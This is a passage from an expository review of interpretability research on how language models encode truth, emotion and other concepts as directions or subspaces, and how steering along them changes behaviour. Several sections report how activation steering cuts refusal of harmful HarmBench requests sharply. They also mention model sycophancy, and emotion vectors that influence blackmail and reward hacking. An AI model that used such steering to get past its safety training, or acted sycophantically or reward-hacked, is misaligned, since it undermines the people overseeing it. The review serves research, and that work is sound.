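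Researchers have tested single directions most thoroughly on the concept of truth. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) review this work in *Truth is Universal*. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small non-linear network to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Other groups soon did the same with linear classifiers, which suggested a "truth direction". Levinstein and Herrmann then found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier failed when they inserted "not" into the statements. Marks and Tegmark found that linear classifiers also failed on negated statements if trained only on affirmative ones, but not if the training data included both.

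Bürger and colleagues explain this with a simple model of the activations:

h ≈ μ_topic + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is a truth direction that reverses under negation. A probe trained on affirmative statements learns roughly t_G + t_P, but truth moves negated statements along t_G − t_P. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, then

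(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

A probe trained on affirmative statements also works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P. It performs at chance on them if the two vectors are equally long, and labels true ones false and false ones true if t_P is longer.

The usual score in this field is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every pair is in the wrong order. At layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, t_G alone scored 0.98 on affirmative and negated statements together. Two principal components accounted for more than 60% of the truth-related variance, and adding statements with "and" or "or" and German translations did not produce a third prominent component. The count of two rests on little data. It uses averages over six topics for each type of statement,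 and the true and false averages for a topic are exact opposites, so each type contributes only six independent vectors. Bürger and colleagues claim only that truth has at least two dimensions.

What the second dimension represents is easier to see from the labels:

| Statement | True? (τ) | Affirmative? (p) | Product (τp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
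| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The product τp is +1 whenever the statement would be true with any "not" removed. The plane therefore encodes both whether the statement is true and whether it would be true without the "not". These two facts are statistically independent in a balanced dataset. Under the definition of Engels and colleagues, the plane is therefore reducible to two scalars, and one direction is enough to read either scalar.

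In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) followed the two vectors through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%, and probes trained on affirmative statements ranked negated ones almost perfectly backwards. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had examined, each vector explained about 33%. In later layers t_G became dominant, and the affirmative probes began to work on negated statements. The formula predicts this order. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional plane is a transitional stage. A plausible explanation is that the model first matches the city with the country and then accounts for "not", but confirming this would require interventions, which these measurements don't include.

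Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found the same reversal in the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, where a direction fitted to affirmative statements scored 0.981 on them and 0.079 on negated ones. He also argues that truth takes up more dimensions when a model knows less about the subject. His evidence is the gap between the direction in which true and false versions of a sentence differ most and a full linear probe:

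| Statements | Direction of greatest difference | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 |
| 250 pairs, many of them obscure | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| 250 pairs from two different datasets | 0.638 | 0.841 |

A linear probe for a yes-or-no concept also scores each activation by projecting it onto a single direction, so the gap between the probe and the direction of greatest difference can't show that truth needs more than one direction. It shows only that another single direction works better, as one would expect when the noise is uneven. The gap is also barely larger for obscure facts (0.062) than for common ones (0.051).

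### Kinds of truth

Representing truth takes a second dimension when "neither" is a possible answer alongside "true" and "false". In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) gave 16 models statements about invented things, such as a city called Staakess in a country called Marbate. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these statements as true or false. They then trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither". The "true" and "false" directions were not opposites, and their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they fill, was 1.93 out of a possible 2.

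They take this as evidence that truth and falsehood do not lie on one axis. But any three equally distinct classes would produce the same number. If their means form an equilateral triangle and the noise is the same in all directions, the directions that pick out two of the corners are 120 degrees apart, and their effective rank by the usual entropy formula is 1.93. The finding shows that "neither" is not midway between true and false, which matters for any lie detector that will be used on statements with unfamiliar names. It does not show whether one direction is enough when every statement is either true or false.

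Statements that take several steps to check are harder still for probes to classify. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on statements about whether exactly two of five listed cities were in Germany. A probe trained on such statements scored 0.82, while one trained on the two-city version scored only 0.57. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did worse on sums with two or three. The longer sentences in these tasks may account for part of the decline, and the researchers did not check how well the models themselves could answer.

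Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a wider range of material on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics transferred well to one another, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, where the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A single probe trained on all of the data together did well on everything, so one direction could cover sycophantic lies too, even though training on the narrower sets had not found it.

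Ying and colleagues could predict almost perfectly which probes would transfer (R² = 0.98) from a similarity measure that takes the covariance of the test data into account:

similarity of w and u = wᵀΣu / √(wᵀΣw · uᵀΣu)

The ordinary cosine, which leaves out Σ, reached only 0.56. The version that includes Σ equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. Two directions can have a low ordinary cosine and still give nearly the same scores, because activations hardly vary along most of the dimensions in which the directions differ.

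Training on more data did not make a single direction reliable in every context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B to basic yes-or-no questions. They included versions in which the user declared an "opposite day" and asked for every answer to be reversed, so that the direction would track facts and not just expected behaviour. Then they replayed a conversation in which a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Answers to basic science questions stayed roughly where they had been along the direction, but true and false answers to questions about chakras swapped sides.

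The model's own answers changed too. Its accuracy fell from 78% to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. The direction may therefore track which answer fits the role the model is playing. The same reversal occurred in a conversation about whether the model is conscious, though the factual answer there is more debatable. Science fiction stories had much less effect. The researchers tested only a few conversations, but even one clear reversal means that a fixed cut-off on this direction can't identify facts in every context.

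### Places, dates and sizes

The derivation for yes-or-no concepts extends to quantities that vary by degree. If a quantity z moves activations along a fixed vector v, so that h = μ + zv plus Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, the log-likelihood of z is

z·vᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) − ½z²·vᵀΣ⁻¹v + a term that does not contain z

Here too, only the projection of h onto one direction matters. The position along that direction need not be proportional to the quantity. Objects range in size from bacteria to planets, so a model might well represent size on a logarithmic scale, which would still take only one number. One number is also enough for qualities such as valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant something is.

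Engels and colleagues cite earlier studies that found one-dimensional representations of longitude, latitude, birth year and death year. Researchers would need separate experiments to learn how a model represents size. Latitude and longitude together do not make location an irreducible plane, because they are independent scalars and a researcher can read each one on its own.

A straight line suits longitude less well than latitude, because longitude wraps around. Fiji and Samoa are neighbours in the Pacific but lie on opposite sides of the 180° meridian, so a straight longitude axis puts them at opposite ends. Tiblias and colleagues found that a sphere fits cities better than a flat map. On a sphere, one projection still gives latitude, because height above the equatorial plane rises steadily from the south pole to the north. Longitude takes two projections because it is an angle around the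 axis.

A model may represent years along a curve even though years are not cyclic. Suppose the years of a century are evenly spaced along a semicircle, the shape that best fitted historical events in tests by Tiblias and colleagues. Projecting them onto the diameter keeps them in order, so one direction is enough to tell which of two events came first. But the projection compresses the years near both ends, so noise makes those dates harder to tell apart. The first decade takes up only 2% of the line, compared with 16% for a decade in the middle.

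Different pairs of scalars can describe the same plane. For example, people's birth and death years are strongly correlated, because few people live past 100. If a model represented the two years on perpendicular axes of equal scale, rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give the midpoint and length of a person's life, which are much closer to independent. A statistical test of reducibility would then split the plane into midpoint and length, while a probe would find birth year and death year just as easily.

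### Predicting whether one direction will steer

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, asked which properties of activations predict whether steering with one vector will work. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, and six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On half of each dataset they computed the difference in means. On the other half they added multiples of this vector to the activations and measured steerability, the rate at which the model's preference for the intended answer grew with the multiple. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

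SNR = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (total variance with the concept + total variance without it)

The total variance is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. The paper also measured how closely the difference within each pair of examples aligns with the average difference, the manifold capacity (roughly, how few random dimensions keep the two clouds separable) and the intrinsic dimension of the differences.

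| Property | Correlation with steerability, range over six models | Same, all models together, controlling for layer | Rank correlation with recovery of a known direction in synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Alignment of pairs | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.07 | −0.42 |

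Unlike the log-odds formula, the SNR counts noise in every direction, including directions that have nothing to do with the concept. For steering this makes sense, because all of that noise can tilt the estimated vector. With n independent examples of each class, the cosine between the estimated and the true difference in means is roughly

1/√(1 + 1/(n·SNR))

With 100 examples, an SNR of 0.1 gives a cosine of 0.95, and an SNR of 0.01 gives 0.71. A low SNR can therefore mean that a good direction exists but the researcher has too few examples to find it.

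The formula also explains the strong result on synthetic data. If the noise there averages out to zero, only sampling error can tilt the estimated vector away from the true one, and the SNR measures this error. In real datasets, the positive and negative texts may also differ systematically in something other than the concept, which would tilt the vector without lowering the SNR.

The correlations with steerability in real models can still help a researcher judge whether a single vector is worth trying, but not whether a second would add anything, because Bhattarai and Alhanai never compare one direction with two. Part of the correlations could arise because a longer vector changes the activations more at the same multiple, but the alignment of pairs does not depend on length and predicts steerability almost as well. Bhattarai and Alhanai stress that they have not shown cause and effect and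 that they tested only multiple-choice answers. Averages over a dataset can also hide inputs on which steering fails.

### Directions that represent and directions that control

The number of directions associated with a behaviour can be much larger than the number needed to control it. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that interventions need to reliably strengthen and weaken it. Adding dimensions should improve control up to that number and make little difference beyond it. They found that one dimension is enough to control refusal that results from safety training, although several different directions work. Even five dimensions are not enough when the model is following an instruction to refuse ordinary requests.

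Several directions can steer a model's behaviour even when control is one-dimensional. Suppose that later layers use only one projection of the activation h, given by r·h. Adding a vector v to h changes this projection by r·v, so every direction that is not perpendicular to r has some effect. Ten mutually perpendicular directions could each have a cosine of 0.32 with r, and each would steer about a third as strongly as r. *From Directions to Cones*, a 2025 paper, considers sets of perpendicular truth directions whose mixtures with non-negative weights all strengthen truthful behaviour. The ten directions in this example would also form such a cone.

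Reading can be redundant in a similar way. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all kinds of truth, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. They obtained five perpendicular directions, and each separated true from false with high accuracy in every domain. The directions may carry overlapping information, so this result doesn't show that the model needs five numbers to represent truth.

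A direction that detects truth across many domains is not necessarily good at changing what a model says. In a smaller Llama model, Ying and colleagues steered along the general direction and along directions specific to single domains, then measured how strongly the model preferred correct answers to wrong ones on 1,024 factual questions. The specific directions raised the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered them by 0.07. These effects are small, changing the odds by about 5% and 7%. The specific directions also had an advantage in this test because most of them came from factual data, while the general one had to cover sycophancy too.

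Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found the opposite combination, a direction that steered well but gave a weaker probe. They measured how much steering changed the probability of the correct continuation relative to a random one, in units of the residual standard deviation. Their own "true" direction had an effect of 0.44. A direction obtained with the method of Bürger and colleagues had nearly the same effect, 0.41, although probes based on it were less accurate and transferred less well to other datasets. A plain difference in means had an effect of only 0.16.

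## When does a concept need several straight dimensions?

Concepts such as emotion, animal or country have many values, and the activations for those values rarely line up along one direction. The next simplest description is a flat subspace. The number of dimensions it needs depends on how the mean activations for the values are arranged, and is at most the number of values.

### The limit for K values

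For two values with Gaussian activations and the same covariance, one projection of the activation contains all the information about which value is present. Now suppose that a concept has K values, with means μ₁ to μ_K and the same covariance matrix Σ. Comparing value k with the last value gives

log-odds of k against K = (μ_k − μ_K)ᵀΣ⁻¹h + constant

There are K − 1 such projections, one for every value except the last. They also determine all other comparisons. For example, the log-odds of value 3 against value 5 are the difference between two of these projections. K values therefore need at most K − 1 dimensions.

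The values of a concept need only one dimension if their mean activations lie on a line, as they do when changing a quantity moves activations along a fixed vector v. Every difference μ_k − μ_K is then a multiple of v, so the only projection needed is the one onto Σ⁻¹v. In general, the number of dimensions needed is the dimension of the smallest affine subspace that contains all the means. The seven days of the week need at most six dimensions, but they need only two if their means lie on a circle, because a circle lies in a plane.

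This count covers only the differences between values. If a researcher also wants to know whether the concept is present, "absent" becomes another value with its own mean. Telling thirty animals apart takes up to 29 dimensions, and also distinguishing them from texts without an animal takes up to 30. The extra dimension captures what the animals have in common, which matters a great deal for steering.

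### Categories as corners of a simplex

A concept with K values needs the full K − 1 dimensions when no value's mean lies in the flat space through the other means. In the most symmetrical case, the means are all equally far apart and form a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three values and a regular tetrahedron for four.

*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews theoretical work on why such shapes might arise. In networks trained to classify, the final-layer representations of the categories converge to the corners of a simplex, which is called neural collapse. Later work extended this result to language models by treating next-token prediction as classification. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) summarises a related finding that a category such as "animal" corresponds to a polytope, usually a simplex, with the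 vectors of its members at the corners.

A simplex is hard to compress because the means vary equally in all K − 1 dimensions. The best r dimensions therefore capture only r/(K − 1) of the variance between the means. For 30 equally distinct animals, the best plane would capture 7%.

However, a simplex is weak evidence of meaningful organisation. Random vectors of equal length in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost perpendicular and almost equally far apart, so the vectors for 30 unrelated words could also form a nearly regular simplex.

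### Emotion on an axis and in a plane

Emotion is a good test because researchers have variously described it with one axis, a plane, or a separate vector for each emotion. The axis is usually valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. The plane adds arousal, which is how activated or calm a person feels. In the circumplex, a well-known psychological model, emotions form a circle in this plane.

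Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, looked for the plane in Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They started from 211,225 texts with labels for 27 emotions and a neutral class, and kept those with exactly one label. They then fitted the axes at each layer as follows:

1. For each emotion, they averaged the activations at the last token of its texts and subtracted the average for neutral texts.
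2. They asked the model to rate the valence and arousal of each emotion word from −1 to 1.
3. They centred the 27 vectors by subtracting their mean, and found the principal components.
4. A ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, found the combination of components that best predicted the valence ratings, and another did the same for arousal. They then made the two axes perpendicular.

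Some of the Llama model's ratings show what each axis can distinguish:

| Emotion | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Relief | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Anger | −0.67 | 0.87 |
| Fear | −0.70 | 0.80 |
| Grief | −0.67 | 0.20 |
| Disappointment | −0.67 | −0.47 |

Valence alone puts anger, grief and disappointment at the same point. Adding arousal separates them, but anger and fear remain close together even with both dimensions.

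In the Llama model, the first principal component alone correlated at 0.89 with the valence ratings, while no single component exceeded 0.54 for arousal. The regression raised these correlations to 0.97 and 0.87. Part of the improvement is unavoidable with only 27 emotions, because an ordinary regression on ten components would reach a correlation of about 0.6 even if the ratings were random.

Human ratings of 44,728 English words provide a more independent test. When Sun and colleagues projected the model's activations for these words onto the axes, the best correlation with the ratings was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. The axes therefore account for about half of the variance in valence ratings and about 5% of the variance in arousal ratings. Sun and colleagues point out that arousal depends on the situation, which a single word does not provide. That is plausible, but then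 the evidence for the arousal axis has to come mainly from steering.

The evidence for a circle is weaker than the evidence for a plane. Sun and colleagues measure circularity as the mean distance from the fitted centre divided by the standard deviation of those distances. The Llama model scored 4.1, and the other two scored 3.1 and 2.8. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would score about 2.8, so only the Llama model's emotions look much like a ring. *Meandering on Manifolds*, a post from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes emotions in the same Llama model as lying on a curved structure. However, its plot of six emotions does not rule out a plane, because it uses UMAP, a non-linear mapping technique that can bend a flat arrangement.

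### Steering in the emotion plane

Sun and colleagues tested whether the axes affect what a model writes by adding them to the Llama model's activations while it answered 130 emotionally neutral prompts. A separate model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Steering along the valence axis raised the valence score by 0.75 in one direction and lowered it by 0.73 in the other. Steering toward higher arousal raised the arousal score by 0.50 and barely changed valence, while steering toward lower arousal reduced the arousal score by only 0.16.

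The plane therefore gives some control over emotional intensity without changing the tone. Changing the tone without affecting intensity works less well. Steering towards positive valence raised arousal by 0.49, about as much as steering along the arousal axis. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the language of emotion, since people tend to rate very pleasant and very unpleasant text as more arousing.

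Steering along the arousal axis also affected behaviour that has no obvious connection with emotion. Without steering, the Llama model refused 86.5% of the harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark. At a steering strength of 0.10, raising arousal reduced this to 82.5%, and lowering arousal increased it to 90.0%. Raising arousal more strongly reduced refusals to 59.5% at a strength of 0.30 and about 5% at 0.45. But between 29% and 71% of the outputs under arousal steering were degenerate at 0.45, compared with fewer than 2% at strengths up to 0.20, so part of that last drop may be due to garbled text.

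Raising arousal also made the model more sycophantic. On questions about politics, its answers matched the user's stated opinion 78% of the time without steering, 84% with arousal raised and 61% with arousal lowered. Valence had a larger effect on this test, but its effect was less consistent across tests. On a benchmark of opinions about language research, steering valence in either direction reduced sycophancy.

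Qwen3-14B required about seven times the steering strength, and its refusal rates still only ranged from 67.0% to 95.5%. Its outputs still contained almost no degenerate text.

As a control, Sun and colleagues also steered along nine random directions, three of them inside the valence-arousal plane, and found almost no effect. The result for those three is puzzling because every direction in the plane is a mixture of the two axes. If the effects of valence and arousal added up, refusals would stay constant along only one line in the plane, and three random directions would be unlikely to all fall close to it.

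The vectors for individual emotions don't fit the plane neatly either. Adding the vector for joy, excitement, anger, fear, disgust or sadness increased refusals on HarmBench. Joy and excitement have high valence and high arousal, so based on the arousal axis they should have reduced refusals. A likely reason is that each emotion vector also contains the shift from neutral to emotional text that all emotions share. The researchers remove this shift by centring before they fit the plane, but adding a whole emotion vector puts it back.

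### Does word choice explain the effect?

Sun and colleagues propose that the emotion plane affects refusal through word choice, a mechanism they call lexical mediation. Refusals tend to use words such as "can't" and "sorry", while compliant answers tend to begin with words like "Here" or "Yes". If these two groups of words lie in different parts of the plane, steering makes one group more likely than the other. The first word then influences how the answer continues.

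Some of the evidence is strong. In the Llama model, 83.4% of refusals began with "I", compared with 4.6% of compliant answers. Raising arousal made words typical of refusal steadily less likely. When Sun and colleagues froze the scores of 21 tokens typical of refusing or complying at their values from the start of the answer, refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0%. Freezing the scores of 21 random tokens had no effect.

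This shows that the model needs to update these tokens' scores to refuse, but not that steering works only through them. Lowering arousal raised refusals by 3.5 percentage points without freezing (from 86.5% to 90.0%) and by 18 points with it (from 26.0% to 44.0%). The effect should have shrunk if freezing had blocked the route by which steering acts. One possible explanation for why it didn't shrink is that the frozen scores already included the effect of steering on the first token. Sun and colleagues suggest that steering may affect planning or attention as well as word choice.

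The model probably represents refusal mainly outside the plane. The refusal direction that earlier researchers found is at 86.5 degrees to the plane, and steering along that direction at a strength of 0.30 reduced refusals on HarmBench to 2.0%. The plane's advantage is that its two axes influence several behaviours. This advantage is limited, since subtracting the fear vector reduced political sycophancy to 57%, slightly further than lowering arousal did.

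### A vector for every emotion

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) took the most detailed approach in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They made a separate vector for each of 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories per emotion, and they averaged its activations over each emotion's stories. They subtracted the average over all emotions from each of these averages, then removed the directions that accounted for half of the variance in its activations on emotionally neutral text.

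The first two principal components of these vectors again resembled valence and arousal. They correlated with human ratings at 0.81 and 0.66 for the 45 emotions that also appeared in a human study. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by this, and expect that a simple text-embedding model might show the same structure.

The two components accounted for 26% and 15% of the variance. If all 171 emotions were equally distinct, the best plane would capture only 2/170, or about 1%. The emotion vectors are therefore much more compressible than equally distinct ones, but 59% of their variance still lies outside the plane. Random error probably explains little of this, because each vector is based on 1,200 stories. Some of it may reflect the kinds of story that suit each emotion, but some distinguishes emotions that are close together in the plane. For example, the vector for "angry" makes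 words such as "rage" and "fury" more likely, while the vector for "afraid" does the same for "panic" and "terror".

Separate vectors are useful when the particular emotion matters. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking a painkiller and asked for help getting more. Raising the stated dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increased activation along the "terrified" vector in the later layers. A valence axis could show that the situation had become worse, but it could not distinguish fear from anger.

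Some effects require less detail. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating system used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. A 212-point increase means an activity would win about 77% of comparisons with one it previously tied with. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated strongly with how well each vector had predicted preferences beforehand (r = 0.85). A single axis might explain much of this result, since "blissful" and "hostile" are at opposite ends of the valence scale. The researchers also report that emotion vectors influence blackmail, sycophancy and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored.

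Even the 171 vectors do not capture everything about emotion, because they track the emotion relevant to the current part of the text, not a lasting state of a character. The researchers trained another linear probe on dialogues covering 15 emotions to find such a state. It did well on most of the test dialogues, but in ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. The researchers suggest that if a lasting state exists, the model represents it non-linearly or retrieves it through attention when needed.

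A subspace of moderate size lies between the plane and the full set of vectors. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, a paper for ICLR 2026, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) built one from neutral sentences and rewrites of them that express particular emotions. They interpret the first principal component as valence, the second as dominance (a feeling of control) and the fourth as arousal. The order of the components evidently depends on the texts and emotions used.

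They then tested the leading 50 dimensions on human-written texts in five languages. In the base version of Llama 3.1-8B, probes limited to these dimensions identified the emotion correctly 39% of the time, compared with 42% for probes using the full activation. In the four other models, the limit lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 percentage points. Fifty dimensions thus keep most, but not all, of the information about emotion that probes can read.

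Reichman and colleagues' results only partly support their claim that the subspace is universal. The average activations for each emotion pointed in similar directions across datasets, with cosines of 0.84 to 0.93. The distances between emotions were much less consistent, and the paper describes the spaces for different datasets in the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 as "essentially mutually unintelligible". On one collection of tweets, probes for several models reached only 11% accuracy, about what guessing among nine emotions would achieve.

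They also trained small networks to steer within 40 dimensions of the subspace. Steering raised the share of texts for which the Llama model named the target emotion from 8% to 84%. The training directly rewarded naming the target emotion, so this result doesn't show that the model's behaviour changed more broadly. It also doesn't show that steering needs 40 dimensions.

### Finding a subspace for a concept with many values

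A category such as "animal" has no natural axes like valence and arousal to help a researcher find its subspace. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of finding subspaces for animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. For each value they collected 100 sentences that end with it, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt". They removed the last word and recorded the activation at the position just before it.

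Most of their methods return an affine subspace, whose points are

p = Lq + b

The offset b is the mean activation for the concept, the k columns of L are perpendicular directions, and q contains k coordinates. One method of finding L computes the difference in mean activation between every pair of the concept's values and keeps the k directions that best summarise these differences. Others take L from the principal components, from factor analysis (which models the noise separately) or from the weights of a linear probe.

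To test a subspace, Appapogu and colleagues draw random coordinates q from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, which gives a random point p near the mean. They then mix this point into the activation while the model answers an ordinary prompt:

h′ = (1 − α)·h + α·p

They reduce α as the answer gets longer, so that the model can still finish the task. They draw 30 points for each of five test prompts, and a language model scores the answers from 0 to 2 on several measures:

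- The concept score, their equivalent of precision, measures whether the answer clearly mentions the concept.
- The diversity score, their equivalent of recall, measures how evenly the answers cover the concept. It is the sum of two normalised entropies, one for individual values such as "lion" and one for categories such as "mammal". If every answer mentioned a lion, both would be zero.
- Two further scores measure whether the text is fluent and follows the original instruction.

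The overall score is the harmonic mean of all four, so a low value on any of them lowers it sharply. The concept score is an imperfect measure of precision because a subspace can reliably produce animals and still contain unrelated information.

These are some of the results for the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, averaged over concepts:

| Method | Concept | Fluency | Instruction | Diversity | Overall |
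|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction (difference in means) | 0.63 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.04 |
| Random points around the concept's mean | 1.12 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Affine subspace (pairwise differences in means) | 1.64 | 1.87 | 1.43 | 1.53 | 1.59 |
| Prompting | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.65 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Appapogu and colleagues conclude that a single direction does not capture such concepts well. In the table, outputs from the affine subspace are only slightly more diverse than those from the single direction, and most of the subspace's advantage comes from outputs that mention the concept more reliably.

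The offset explains much of this. Setting b to zero while keeping the directions in L consistently lowered the scores. Pairwise differences describe how a lion differs from a salmon or an owl, and whatever all animals have in common cancels out. A subspace built from these differences and centred on zero can therefore lack the component that makes the model write about animals, and adding the mean restores it.

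In this benchmark, the location of the subspace mattered more than its number of dimensions. Scores for the affine methods were broadly stable between one and 16 dimensions, with slight improvements for some concepts. Even a line did fairly well if it passed through the concept's mean. However, the benchmark does not establish how many dimensions a concept needs. Some of the variety in the answers may come from the different prompts, which would make the score less sensitive to the number of dimensions.

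Random points around the mean did well in Gemma-3-1B but much worse in the three larger models, where location alone is evidently not enough and the directions in L matter more.

The comparison may also be unfair to single directions, which have no offset in this benchmark. If their coordinate is drawn from the same zero-centred distribution, half of the samples push the model away from the concept. The researchers also tried the usual method, adding the vector to the activation, and found that it made answers less diverse, often repeating a few members of the concept. This loss of diversity supports using several dimensions more directly than the overall scores do.

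### What sampling can do

Adding one vector at a fixed strength always shifts the activation by the same amount. Sampling the vector from a subspace varies the shift, so the model can mention a horse in one answer and a penguin in the next. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces*, a paper listed at ICML, presents this variety as the main practical advantage over steering with one direction.

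Sampling a point between known values can evidently also lead the model to values that were missing from the data. Appapogu and colleagues left some values or whole categories out when they fitted each subspace, then counted how often the model's answers mentioned anything that was not in the fitting data. In Gemma-3-1B, the affine subspace from pairwise differences produced 72 such mentions for animals, compared with 41 for the single direction. The counts were 36 and 11 for countries, and 73 and 29 for vehicles.

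Days of the week allow a comparison across all four models:

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction (difference in means) | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Affine subspace (pairwise differences in means) | 1.81 | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.71 |
| Prompting | 0.86 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The affine subspace works better than the single direction in every model, but asking for the concept in a prompt works slightly better than the subspace in the three larger ones. The same is true for the other concepts, so a prompt is probably the better choice for a researcher who only wants varied text about animals. The subspace is more useful for studying how a model represents concepts.

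### Many vectors for one concept

Researchers can also end up with many vectors for a concept that has only one dimension, because a linear probe's vector changes with the training data and the training run. *Beyond Single Concept Vector* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single vector with a Gaussian Concept Subspace, a Gaussian distribution of probe vectors for the same concept. Researchers can draw vectors from this distribution for steering. In tests that included emotion steering, Zhao and colleagues found that these vectors could potentially balance the strength of the effect against the fluency of the text.

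Each vector in this distribution is another estimate of the same thing, such as the direction for joy. Despite its name, the distribution therefore differs from a subspace for a concept with several dimensions, such as an affine subspace for animals, where different points represent a lion and an owl.

Collecting more data also helps distinguish sampling error from real structure in a concept. Suppose a concept has one true direction and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01, as defined by Bhattarai and Alhanai. Two differences in means from separate samples, each with 100 examples per class, would typically be about 60 degrees apart. With 10,000 examples per class, the angle would shrink to about 8 degrees. The spread at the smaller sample size extends over many dimensions, but it comes from sampling error, not from the structure of the concept. The means for lions and owls, by contrast, stay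 apart however many sentences the researcher collects.

Collecting more data is therefore a simple way to tell the two cases apart, provided all the samples come from the same kind of text. If we train one probe to detect joy in film reviews and another to detect it in private letters, their vectors may remain different even with unlimited data, because the model may represent joy differently in the two settings.

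## When does a concept need a curve or a surface?

A flat subspace shows how many dimensions a concept occupies, but it allows every combination of coordinates in them. The weekdays, for example, use only a ring of points in their plane, and the middle of the ring corresponds to no day. A curve or surface includes this restriction. The extra detail is worthwhile if points between the known values also mean something, or if later layers compute with the position along the curve.

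### Finding circles without labels

Engels and colleagues found their circles with sparse autoencoders. Two latents could span the plane of a circle, but both would then have to be active at nearly every point, which the sparsity penalty discourages. An SAE can lower the penalty by learning many latents that point in different directions within the plane, so that only a few are active at a time. Neighbouring latents then have a high cosine similarity, and a search for groups of similar latents should find the plane. The researchers proceeded as follows:

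1. They sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, into 1,000 clusters according to the angles between their directions.
2. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from its latents alone, ignoring texts on which none of these was active.
3. They plotted the rebuilt activations along pairs of principal components and computed the irreducibility indices for these planes.

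"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" reports circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, found by inspecting about half of its clusters of sparse autoencoder features by eye. The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components, because the first tracks how strongly the concept is present. Since the circle's radius grows with this strength, the whole shape is closer to a cone, which is a surface.

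The researchers ranked all 1,000 clusters by the product of the separability index and one minus the mixture index. The weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. Combining the two indices differently moved the months down to 105th but left the weekdays and years near the top. The researchers already knew about the circles when they ranked the clusters, so the ranks are more a check on the indices than on the circles.

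A simpler clustering method produced about 2,700 clusters in Mistral 7B, a more capable model. The researchers inspected roughly 2,000 of them and again found the weekdays and months, this time with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. They found no other feature that was both obviously interesting and clearly irreducible, and they say they do not know why. The search may have missed some because of the limit to two dimensions mentioned earlier, because the clustering missed them, or because the researchers failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters. There may also be few such features to find. The search therefore gives little idea of how common they are.

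### Replacing the day on the circle

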